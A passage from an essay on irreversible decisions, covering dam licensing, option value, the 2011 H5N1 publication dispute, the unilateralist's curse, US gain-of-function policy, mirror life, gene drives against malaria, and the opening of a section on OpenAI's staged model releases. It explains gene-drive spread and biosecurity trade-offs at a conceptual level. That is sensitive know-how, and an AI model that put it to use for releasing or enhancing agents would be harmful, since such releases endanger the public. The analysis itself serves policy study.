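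*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, points out that delay can also close off a choice, because the opportunity to act may pass. In the example, if there is more than about a 13% chance that the money will be gone by the time she has her answer, waiting is worth less than 5.2 and she should build now.

The Interior Department's 1960 advice meets these tests fairly well. Other rivers could supply the power, so a few years' delay would do little harm, and the department named a problem that further work might solve. It could argue for waiting in its letter without showing that the dam was a bad idea.

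Waiting is useless if the only way to learn is to build. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree with Freeman that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where companies find out how much is there by drilling exploratory wells. They think the uncertainty in most environmental disputes can be reduced without development. For instance, biologists can study whether a forest plant has medical uses without anyone cutting down the forest.

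Even with dependent learning, the value of the plan depends heavily on how much she must build before she learns anything. Suppose a pilot project covering a share *s* of the site would reveal the answer before she decides about the rest. The whole plan is then worth 5.2*s* + 6(1 − *s*), which is more than 5.2 for any pilot smaller than the full project and rises as the pilot gets smaller. This favors building in stages, although the argument suits oil wells better than dams, because building a tenth of a dam reveals little. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, confirms that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible.

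More general models further weaken the case for waiting. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning favors a more cautious first step only under certain conditions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined a case in which people consume something that may be toxic while scientists are still studying it. Expecting to know more soon gives people a reason to consume less now, since they will have done themselves less harm if the news is bad. But it also gives them a reason to carry on, since they can cut back later if they need to.

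They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if a person's prudence is more than twice her absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures how much she dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how much an uncertain future makes her set aside today. If *u* is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, the condition is

−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′)

For a common type of utility function, in which risk aversion is inversely proportional to consumption, this holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Many economic models assume a higher value. This complication doesn't arise with the dam because the choice is all or nothing, and building now leaves nothing to adjust later.

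### Money that nobody can get back

Spending can be irreversible too. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of equipment such as a fishing fleet, which its owners cannot easily convert to another use. Waiting before buying the boats has an option value for the same reason that waiting before damming a canyon does.

At Hells Canyon, both kinds of irreversibility favored delay, because the dam would have flooded the canyon and the $257 million spent on it could not have been recovered. With greenhouse gases, the two conflict. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which favors cutting emissions early, but much of the spending on cleaner equipment cannot be recovered, which favors waiting until scientists know more. Pindyck and another economist, Charles Kolstad, have both studied this conflict. Which reason is stronger depends on how long each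 effect lasts, how much each would cost to reverse and how quickly scientists will learn more.

### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turned option value into a rule for regulators. Under its Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. At the dam, the option costs the 4 units of lost earnings.

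The separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. Sunstein gives two reasons for it. People tend not to appreciate how large the expected loss from even an unlikely catastrophe is. Regulators may also face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

The first principle concerns permanent harm and the second concerns severe harm, so it is useful to keep them apart. Someone who wants extra safeguards for a decision that risks both can use both principles, but should say which precautions each one supports. Waiting for information fits the first, while a large safety margin may make sense under the second even if nobody expects to learn anything.

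The first principle does not always favor regulation, because precautions can be irreversible too. Sunstein also limits the second principle, since eliminating the worst case may create problems far more serious than those it solves.

Another difficulty with the first principle is that it is meant for regulators who lack information about how large and how likely a harm is, but they need that information to judge whether the option is worth what they would give up for it. In the example, giving up 4 units is reasonable if the chance of bad news is 0.4 and too much if it is 0.3. Regulators who follow the principle will look for an option and be willing to give up something for it, but they can't use the principle to work out how much.

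### The double-counting objection

An economist might object that none of this requires a special rule. The table of choices for the dam contains only probabilities, gains and losses, and the case for waiting follows from ordinary averages. An analyst who calculated that waiting was worth 6 and then added a quasi-option value of 4.8 would count the same benefit twice.

Fisher and Hanemann largely agree with Freeman. They accept that a properly structured analysis produces quasi-option value, and that nobody can estimate it separately and add it in. It is not a distinct kind of benefit, "provided the benefit analysis is done correctly". But they reply that analysts often do it incorrectly, by replacing uncertain quantities with averages even though officials could postpone the decision until they know more. Quasi-option value then corrects for that mistake, and they found it to be substantial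 in some plausible cases.

If they are right, option value supports only the weaker claim about irreversibility, and anyone who thinks permanence matters in itself needs a different argument for saving the canyon.

The reply still gives institutions a practical reason for extra procedure. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to report irreversible commitments but not to calculate the value of waiting. Stone found surprisingly few references to option value or expected utility in the writing of advocates of precaution, and doubted that anyone could state a principle that applied to every risk and was more useful than "take care". A rule that makes officials stop before an irreversible step can correct a predictable error without requiring each of them to build a decision tree.

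However, a rule that favored delay before every irreversible step would often be wrong. In the example, the correction is worth 4.8 when an answer is certain to arrive and nothing when no answer is coming, but such a rule would treat the two cases alike. A better rule would require officials to write down what they expect to learn by waiting, when they expect to learn it, and what would be lost in the meantime. It should also set a date for the decision, because an agency that can always order another study can block a dam indefinitely without showing that the canyon is worth more.

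## The 2011 bird flu papers

Nobody could build a dam at Hells Canyon without a license, so one commission could impose a wait. A scientific result is harder to hold back, because several people may each be able to publish it, and none of them can then make readers forget it. The US government faced this problem in late 2011 over two unpublished papers on H5N1, the influenza strain usually called bird flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. It hardly ever spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily.

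### From redaction to publication

Two laboratories had produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might behave in people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

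The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members and others involved said this was a first, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The advice was not binding. Officials promised in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) to work on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

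On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and the journals held the papers back. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), favored full publication on public health grounds, once officials had prepared the public and reviewed the safety of the work. The group agreed that redacting the papers would not work. Nobody had a system for sending the missing details only to the right laboratories, and countries would first have to agree on who qualified and who was liable for a leak. The methods were also so familiar that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was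 missing.

The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data and methods after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted this advice in April, while the Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work. Both papers were published, and the blog Emptywheel noted that *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and made it available without a subscription.

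### What publication made permanent

Once the methods and results were published, no one could control their spread. A journal can retract a paper, just as a developer can delete the download page for an AI model's weights, but neither can delete the copies other people have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. Even the general conclusion was an information hazard, because it told readers that an attempt to make H5N1 spread through the air might succeed. The board still wanted the conclusion published so that governments would know about the threat and could prepare for it.

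People could still control almost everything else. The modified viruses stayed in high-security laboratories, which could move or destroy them, although the WHO group saw no point in destroying material that was useful for research. Governments could withdraw funding, and scientists could postpone the next experiments, as they were already doing. Publication was irrevocable, but it did not by itself cause an irreversible outcome. Someone who wanted to use the papers to kill a great many people would still have needed a laboratory and the skills to work in it, and somebody might have stopped them before they finished.

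### Severity and finality in the board's reasons

Members of the NSABB defended the December recommendation mainly by pointing to how severe the consequences could be. "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous", the board's chair, Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. In a joint statement in *Science*, the members raised the possibility of a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918.

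Finality mattered more in another idea the members discussed, a voluntary halt to publishing such results until scientists and governments agreed on what to do. They thought a short halt would do little harm to science and significantly reduce the risk. This is close to the argument from option value, since a journal that withholds a paper keeps the choice of publishing it later, and publication can't be undone.

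The delay brought new information. Fouchier and Kawaoka clarified their results, and the board saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature and heard a classified security briefing. In January its members had written that one of the teams had kept the virus highly pathogenic, meaning that it still caused severe disease. By March, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority no longer thought that either paper described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's did. So the majority changed its mind about how easily someone could misuse the papers and how useful they would be, although the potential harm from a pandemic and the permanence of publication had not changed since December.

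The board's test for withholding information still made too little allowance for permanence. It supported open publication unless the information could be directly misused to create a significant "near-term" risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. But a paper that was hard to misuse in 2012 will still be available when equipment is cheaper and more people have the skills. Because publication can't be undone, the board should also have asked what the paper would make possible in twenty years. Publishing may still be the right choice, because other researchers may well find the same result by then. If somebody else would have published it three years later, publishing now gives a malicious reader a three-year head start, even though the paper stays public forever.

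If officials could have put the same details on a secure server and cut off flu laboratories' access at the first sign of trouble, the worst case would still have been the same pandemic. But they could reasonably have allowed access on weaker evidence of safety, because they could have reversed the decision. The government promised a similar arrangement in December, but access would have been revocable only if readers kept the details to themselves, and the WHO group doubted that anyone could guarantee this across so many countries.

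The board could also have required a larger majority to approve publication, since publication could not be undone. Fouchier's paper received twelve of eighteen votes, or two thirds, so a rule requiring three quarters would have blocked it. Such a rule, like a high standard of proof in court, is justified only if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Here, wrongly publishing would have to be much worse than wrongly withholding, which supporters of openness denied.

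### The case for openness

Their main argument was that a similar virus might evolve naturally. If health officials knew which genetic changes mattered, they could watch for them in birds, pigs and people, and choose better strains for vaccines. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he believed the board reversed itself partly because it had come to understand this better.

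The dissenters doubted that the benefit would arrive soon. Viruses in the wild might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so officials who concentrated on the published mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. These objections weaken the case for publishing at once. But faster surveillance would resolve the second objection, and knowing what to look for is a reason to build it.

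Openness also helps scientists check and extend a result. Zimmer (2011), in *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. A system of approved access would probably leave such people out, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

Most of the board also worried about diplomacy. Surveillance of H5N1 depends on affected countries sending samples abroad, and WHO members had agreed only in May 2011 on a framework for sharing both viruses and the benefits of research on them. If the United States appeared to be keeping useful findings from those countries, they might become less willing to cooperate. Secrecy can therefore do lasting damage too, because a health ministry that feels cheated may not trust the next agreement even if the withheld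 paper is later published.

### The unilateralist's curse

The H5N1 papers went through several committees before they appeared. In other cases, each person who holds dangerous information decides alone whether to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such people will release harmful information too often, even if all of them care only about the common good. Each person's estimate of the value of releasing it contains some error, and the person who acts is usually the one with the most favorable estimate. This "unilateralist's curse" resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

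Suppose that a release would in fact do harm, and that each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of mistakenly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.1 and there are ten people, this comes to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the group makes a harmful release about two times out of three even though each person is right nine times out of ten.

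If people's errors stay the same size, *p* falls as the release becomes more harmful, because people rarely mistake an obvious disaster for a good idea. Greater severity therefore weakens the curse. In one version of the model, the release has a true value of −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of judging the release beneficial, and with four people the chance of a release is about 50%. The curse can still be dangerous for catastrophic risks, because there is little evidence about them and people's estimates may differ widely.

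Being able to withdraw a release reduces the harm that follows from it, but does not change the chance that somebody makes it. In the earlier example, a mistake does 100 units of harm if it is permanent and 55 on average if it can be repaired.

| People able to release | Chance of a release | Expected harm if permanent | Expected harm if others can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 5.5 |
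| 5 | 41% | 41 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 65 | 35.8 |
| 50 | 99% | 99 | 54.7 |

Ten people who can each make a release that can be withdrawn do about as much expected harm as four who can each make a permanent one. Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is milder when an act can be undone, but persists because people waste resources undoing mistakes and may not notice the harm at once. They also warn of a tug-of-war between people who disagree. If any one of ten people can withdraw a good release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that somebody withdraws it is also 65%. The power to withdraw works better when one body or a majority holds it.

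Restraint also becomes less likely to hold over time, because people who withhold a result can publish it later but cannot undo publication. If the ten people reconsider a year later and make new, independent errors, the chance of at least one release over the two years rises to 88%. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he changed his mind because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which helped to start the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but he could not take the idea back.

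### Talking, discounting and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to share evidence before anyone acts. The meetings in Geneva and at the NSABB did this fairly well because participants could read the papers in full and question the researchers. But sharing evidence requires people to know who else holds the information, and telling them may spread the hazard.

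Someone who cannot consult the others can discount her own judgment by asking how good the release is likely to be if everyone else thinks it a bad idea, since her decision changes the outcome only in those cases. In a version of the model where projects are equally likely to be good or bad, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. The reasoning is sound, but few scientists could say how many others are in the same position or rate a flu paper on the model's scale.

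They can also defer to a rule or a vote. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 65%, but the chance that six or more do is only about 1 in 7,000. The second figure depends heavily on independence. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of error would be 10% with or without a vote, so there would be no curse for a vote to reduce. The NSABB's members were probably closer to this case than to full independence. They read the same papers and heard the same briefings, and all of them changed their recommendation on Kawaoka's paper.

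Deferring to national law can recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone. It is also unclear who should vote. If only people capable of the act may vote, the vote favors those who liked the idea enough to develop the ability and excludes anyone who stopped because they thought it dangerous. The H5N1 researchers deferred to others before publishing, but each team had already chosen to do its experiments. The NSABB said that reviewers should catch such problems early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready.

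In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions already handle many of these situations. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them and someone can still stop the process. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of disaster, and he cites the flu experiments as an example. Defenders of the experiments relied on internal review and on reviewers with similar priorities, safeguards designed for ordinary research.

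A stronger objection is that many people who defied their peers did good, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the past might not have gone better if everyone had conformed, though they suspect that people remember successful defiance better than failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes this concession. Irrevocability explains only some of the difference between good and bad defiance. Readers can ignore a dissident's mistaken book, while Australians still live with the rabbits that Thomas Austin released in 1859. But Ellsberg's leak was irrevocable too. It differed from Austin's release in how much harm a mistake could do, so a rule against acting alone should apply to acts that are both hard to undo and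 capable of severe harm.

### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The day before the NSABB reversed itself, the US government introduced a policy that made agencies review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1 (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). The policy moved the main check from the finished paper to the experiment, which officials can still stop. Later policies were still based on a list of pathogens, up to a revision in 2024.

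In May 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that told NIH and other agencies to pause or review "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the permanent replacement issued on July 20, 2026, states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance".

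The new policy bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. One of those outcomes is making a biological agent more transmissible, so experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would probably no longer qualify. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the rules can apply to any biological agent, whether or not it is on a list. Borderline projects may still receive funding after review by their institution, the funding agency and an independent national body. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have 120 days to explain how they will apply the policy.

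Some scientists who want tighter control are uneasy about the policy's wording. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to scare people away from infectious disease research in general. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and those suspensions continue.

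Tuberculosis can kill, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so officials would have time after an escape to trace the people infected. An airborne flu could spread worldwide before anyone found its source. Reviewers would have better grounds for treating the two differently if they asked how hard an escape would be to contain, as well as how much harm it might do. They would still need to stop an experiment that made tuberculosis drug-resistant, because that would take away the treatment.

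The ban has gaps. Designing a new biological agent on a computer remains allowed unless a foreign or other "entity of concern" is involved, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. It therefore controls laboratory work but not necessarily the designs, which people can copy as easily as a paper. The ban also excludes privately funded research, and Jones Day (2026) quotes the government's admission that stopping it everywhere would take new legislation.

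### Mirror life before anyone can make it

The 2026 policy also denies federal money to research on mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In theory, such microbes could threaten every living thing on Earth. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 a group of scientists called for researchers not to create them.

Acting this early avoids much of what made the H5N1 case difficult. There was no finished manuscript to redact and no career resting on its publication. Nobody can make a mirror microbe yet, so *N* in the formula for the unilateralist's curse is still zero, and an agreement made now can include skeptics who would never develop that ability. The best argument for the flu experiments also doesn't apply. H5N1 might become transmissible in nature, so learning how could help people prepare, but nobody expects a mirror microbe to arise naturally.

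The disadvantage is that people know less about what they are giving up. Microbiologists faced a similar choice in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Mirror life research may never reach a similar point, because the final test of whether a mirror microbe could survive outside a laboratory would require making one. Researchers can study some of the danger without making one, for example by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. 虎嗅网 reports that scientists disagree about a ban and that no government has yet passed a law against the research. A funding ban is easy to lift if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but a microbe that had established itself in the soil might be impossible to remove.

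## Releasing gene drives against malaria

A gene drive is a genetic change that scientists build to spread through a wild species. Some of them hope to release one deliberately among the mosquitoes that carry malaria, whereas a mirror microbe would reach the soil only through an accident or an attack. A released drive may be impossible to recall. But malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and those deaths are irreversible too.

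### How a drive spreads

An ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring, and a gene drive raises that to nearly 100%. Mosquitoes carry chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. The drive sits on one chromosome and uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to cut the matching spot on the other. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying the drive from the first chromosome. The cells that produce the mosquito's eggs or sperm then have the drive on both chromosomes, so nearly all its offspring inherit it, and the copying repeats in them. Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends instead, which typically leaves a mutation that makes the chromosome resistant to further cutting by the drive.

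Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the condition for a rare drive to spread. Let *P* be the chance that the cell copies the drive after a cut, and *f* the reproductive success of a carrier compared with a wild animal. A carrier with one copy passes the drive to a share (1 + *P*)/2 of its offspring, against one half for an ordinary gene, so the drive becomes more common when

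*f*(1 + *P*) > 1

If *P* is 0.5 and the drive reduces its carriers' reproductive success by 10%, the left side is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. While the drive is rare, its frequency grows by 35% a generation, or about a hundredfold in 15 generations. An ordinary gene with the same effect would become 10% rarer each generation, so a company that regrets releasing an ordinary modified insect can stop and let natural selection remove the trait. Ending releases would not stop a self-sustaining drive. Traps or insecticide would have to reach almost every carrier, because a few survivors could start the spread again.

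Noble and colleagues found in simulations that releasing 10 animals in a population of 500, with the values of *P* and *f* above, nearly guaranteed an invasion. Chance is more likely to wipe out a small release in species that lay many eggs, so by their formula the equivalent number for *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main malaria mosquitoes in Africa, is about 32. In their simulations of five linked populations, one migrant every two generations was enough to make escape from the first population almost certain.

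In the simulations, resistant animals eventually outcompeted the drive, but only after it had spread widely, so resistance was less of a safeguard than some researchers had hoped. The resistant mutations the drive had created also remained, and on average most of the population was permanently altered even where the drive itself was temporary. These results come from models, and they cover only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses a population, for instance by making females sterile, might kill off its local hosts before it could spread to another population.

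Noble and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining drives best suit uses such as malaria prevention, where the aim is to reach every wild population of the species. The ability to spread that widely is dangerous when the aim is local. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) examine the risk of accidental spread from New Zealand, which wants to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. A drive that rid New Zealand of possums could do great harm if it reached Australia, where possums are native.

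### Testing in phases

The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommends moving from the laboratory to the field in steps adapted from World Health Organization guidance on modified mosquitoes.

| Phase | Setting | What researchers should know before going further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Preparation | On paper | What will count as success, how to confine the organism and how to limit harm |
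| 1. Laboratory research | Laboratories and small cages | Whether the drive works and stays stable over generations, how it affects its carriers, and where else it cuts their DNA |
| 2. Field research | Islands, isolated sites or large outdoor cages | How the organisms behave in natural conditions and affect wild relatives and other species |
| 3. Staged release | A series of open sites | How large a release the drive needs, whether disease falls and how the ecosystem responds |
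| 4. Surveillance | Wherever the drive has spread | Whether the effect lasts and whether anything else has changed |

Researchers set their thresholds in phase 0, before they have results to defend. The report's hypothetical thresholds include a fall of more than 60% in the target population and less than 1% interbreeding with related species over ten generations.

Gene drives against malaria have reached phase 1 of testing. According to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, researchers from Target Malaria, a nonprofit consortium, controlled mosquitoes in large indoor cages over the course of a year with a drive that makes females sterile. In December 2025 they reported that another design, which also produces mostly males, had eliminated caged populations without generating resistance.

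Staged testing works when the project can stop after any stage, which is doubtful from phase 2 onward. If a few dozen mosquitoes can spread a drive across a continent, even the smallest open-air trial could amount to nearly a full release, and staging would offer little benefit. Noble and colleagues warned that even contained field trials could lead to spread across borders, including from islands that look isolated. Outdoor cage trials and releases of modified mosquitoes without a drive avoid most of this danger, but researchers can't learn from either how a drive spreads through a wild population.

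The National Academies concluded in 2016 that there was too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive, but enough potential benefit to justify laboratory work and highly controlled field trials. American law requires environmental impact statements that list irretrievable commitments of resources, but the Academies considered these statements unsuitable for describing the risks of gene drives. They preferred ecological risk assessment, which traces causes and estimates the probability of particular outcomes.

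They also recommended that regulators consider two distinguishing features of gene drives: their intentional spread and their potentially irreversible effects on the environment. Neither is a measure of how bad the effects would be, so this is a rare official document that treats irreversibility as a separate reason for scrutiny. They explained that these features make the risks more uncertain and a thorough assessment more important. That supports the weaker claim about irreversibility, because the scrutiny is useful for what it might reveal.

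### Drives that fade and drives that overwrite

Some designs are meant to make release less final. A split drive keeps the cutting protein and the guide that directs it in separate places, so the drive works only in animals that inherit both. A daisy-chain drive has several parts in a row. Part C helps part B spread, and B helps A, which carries the useful trait. Nothing helps C spread, so natural selection gradually removes it, then B, then A. *Global Governing Bodies* describes such drives as designed to disappear from a population after a period.

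Officials can stop a fading drive by ending the releases, though resistant mutations might remain. But the protection against malaria fades too, so someone has to keep paying for new releases. World spending on malaria was only $3.9 billion in 2024, less than half of the 2025 target, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*. For a poor country, much of the appeal of a self-sustaining drive is the same persistence that makes it frightening.

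The other approach is to release a second drive that cuts out the first drive's change and restores the original sequence, with small alterations so that the first drive cannot cut it again. By 2016 researchers had demonstrated this in laboratory yeast. Nobody has released a gene drive in the wild, so the method has not been tested there.

Even if it worked perfectly, an overwriting drive would not restore the original population. The cutting protein and its guide would stay in the genome, where they might continue to cause damage. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* describes the result as another population replacement, which leaves synthetic genetic material in the species permanently. The overwriting drive may also miss animals whose resistant mutations it cannot recognize. Because it acts on genes, it would not directly undo ecological harm that had already occurred, such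 as predators starving or plants losing their pollinator. If the first drive wiped out the mosquitoes, an overwriting drive could not be used. Scientists could reintroduce wild mosquitoes from a colony kept for the purpose, although this could also bring malaria back. The National Academies note that reintroducing a lost species has sometimes reversed ecological damage.

*Gene Drive Briefing Slides Final* (2017), which presents the National Academies' recommendations, advises regulators not to rely on a reversal drive alone to limit damage. That advice seems right. A regulator who approved a release because of an untested reversal drive would repeat the mistake the Supreme Court made when it gave deported immigrants less protection, partly because of a return policy that barely existed.

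### Deaths during the delay

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, up from 598,000 the year before, according to The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026), which cites the World Health Organization. About 95% of the deaths were in Africa, and three quarters of those were among children under five.

A supporter of release can argue that malaria deaths are at least as irreversible as any harm a drive might do to an ecosystem. As Brennan said of Nancy Cruzan's feeding tube, a mistake in either direction is irrevocable. On this view, officials who demand another five years of study are also making an irreversible choice, because children will die of malaria in those years.

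An opponent can answer that a government that declines to release a drive this year can still release it next year, but cannot reverse a release. On this view, deaths during a delay are a drawback of waiting, like the dam's lost earnings, because they do not restrict what the government can do later.

The two sides rely on the two conceptions of irreversibility that Sunstein distinguished. The first is the loss of flexibility. Under it, only the release is irreversible, but the deaths that occur during a delay still count in full as a harm of waiting. The second is the loss of something irreplaceable, which includes every child who dies and might include a mosquito species.

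That price can be compared with what waiting might prevent. Suppose a sound drive would save 100,000 lives a year. There is a chance *p* that it has a hidden flaw that would cost *H* lives, and another year of study has a chance *q* of finding the flaw if it exists. Waiting is then worthwhile when

*pqH* > (1 − *p*) × 100,000

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, the flaw would have to cause about 20 million deaths to justify a year's delay, or 3.8 million if *p* is 5%. These numbers are invented, and much of the feared harm is to ecosystems, which is hard to express in lives. But as with the dam, the case for delay depends heavily on the chance of learning something in time.

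The 100,000 matters just as much, and supporters exaggerate it if they attribute all 610,000 deaths to delay. Delay adds only the deaths that a drive would prevent and other measures would not. TRT World cites a World Health Organization estimate that newer tools, including better nets and vaccines, helped avert about a million deaths in 2024. In Burkina Faso, reported malaria deaths fell without a gene drive from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). But The ICIR reports that mosquitoes in 48 of 53 reporting countries have developed resistance to the main insecticides used in nets. If existing tools keep losing their effect, delay will lead to more deaths that a drive could have prevented.

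The death toll is also a reason for caution. Noble and colleagues thought most laboratory drives were unlikely to cause ecological changes if they escaped. They worried more that an unauthorized release would turn the public against methods that could save millions of lives. The National Academies also worried that the apparent efficiency of gene drives would lead people to demand a release in a crisis before anyone understood the ecological effects or had a plan for limiting them.

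### Field work in 2026

In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved Target Malaria's release of modified mosquitoes, and the villages involved also agreed to it. These mosquitoes produced mostly male offspring, but Target Malaria (2025) stressed that they carried no gene drive. On August 11 the team released about 16,000 of them in the village of Souroukoudingan, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*. A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. They then halted all its activities and ordered the remaining samples destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025).

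The government later ended the project permanently, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that it had followed national law since 2012. The government could still reverse its decision to allow the release because the mosquitoes carried no drive (*P* was zero), and a trait without a drive dies out if it makes its carriers even slightly less likely to survive or reproduce. If the mosquitoes had carried a working drive of the kind Noble and colleagues modeled, the release would have been 500 times the size needed to start an invasion, and sealing the laboratory would not have stopped it.

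No one has yet released a gene-drive mosquito, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Researchers in Uganda are studying male-producing mosquitoes under controlled conditions, and Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute presented its own gene-drive mosquito technology in June 2026, as The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026) reports. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence and make the final decision themselves. He has also asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. Ali Tapsoba, a campaigner in Burkina Faso, wants a moratorium on the research because he thinks the environmental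 consequences of reducing mosquito populations are unpredictable.

Governments have discussed the question for years under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on protecting nature. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports that an expert group studied the risks of gene drives in 2019, but countries disagreed about how strictly to control them. Synthetic biology, the wider field that includes gene drives, again drew intense debate at a preparatory meeting that ended in August 2026. The treaty's members adopted a decision on it at their conference in Yerevan that October.

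National approval is poorly suited to an organism that crosses borders. Burkina Faso has shut down Target Malaria's work there, but the project is also carrying out preparatory studies in neighboring Ghana. If Ghana one day approved a self-sustaining drive, mosquitoes could carry it north into Burkina Faso.

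## OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and gpt-oss

Copying the weights of an AI model costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot control the copies, although weights do not spread by themselves as a gene drive does. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has treated this lack of control as a reason for extra care. It published the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2025 it delayed its two gpt-oss models while it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them.

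### What publication ends

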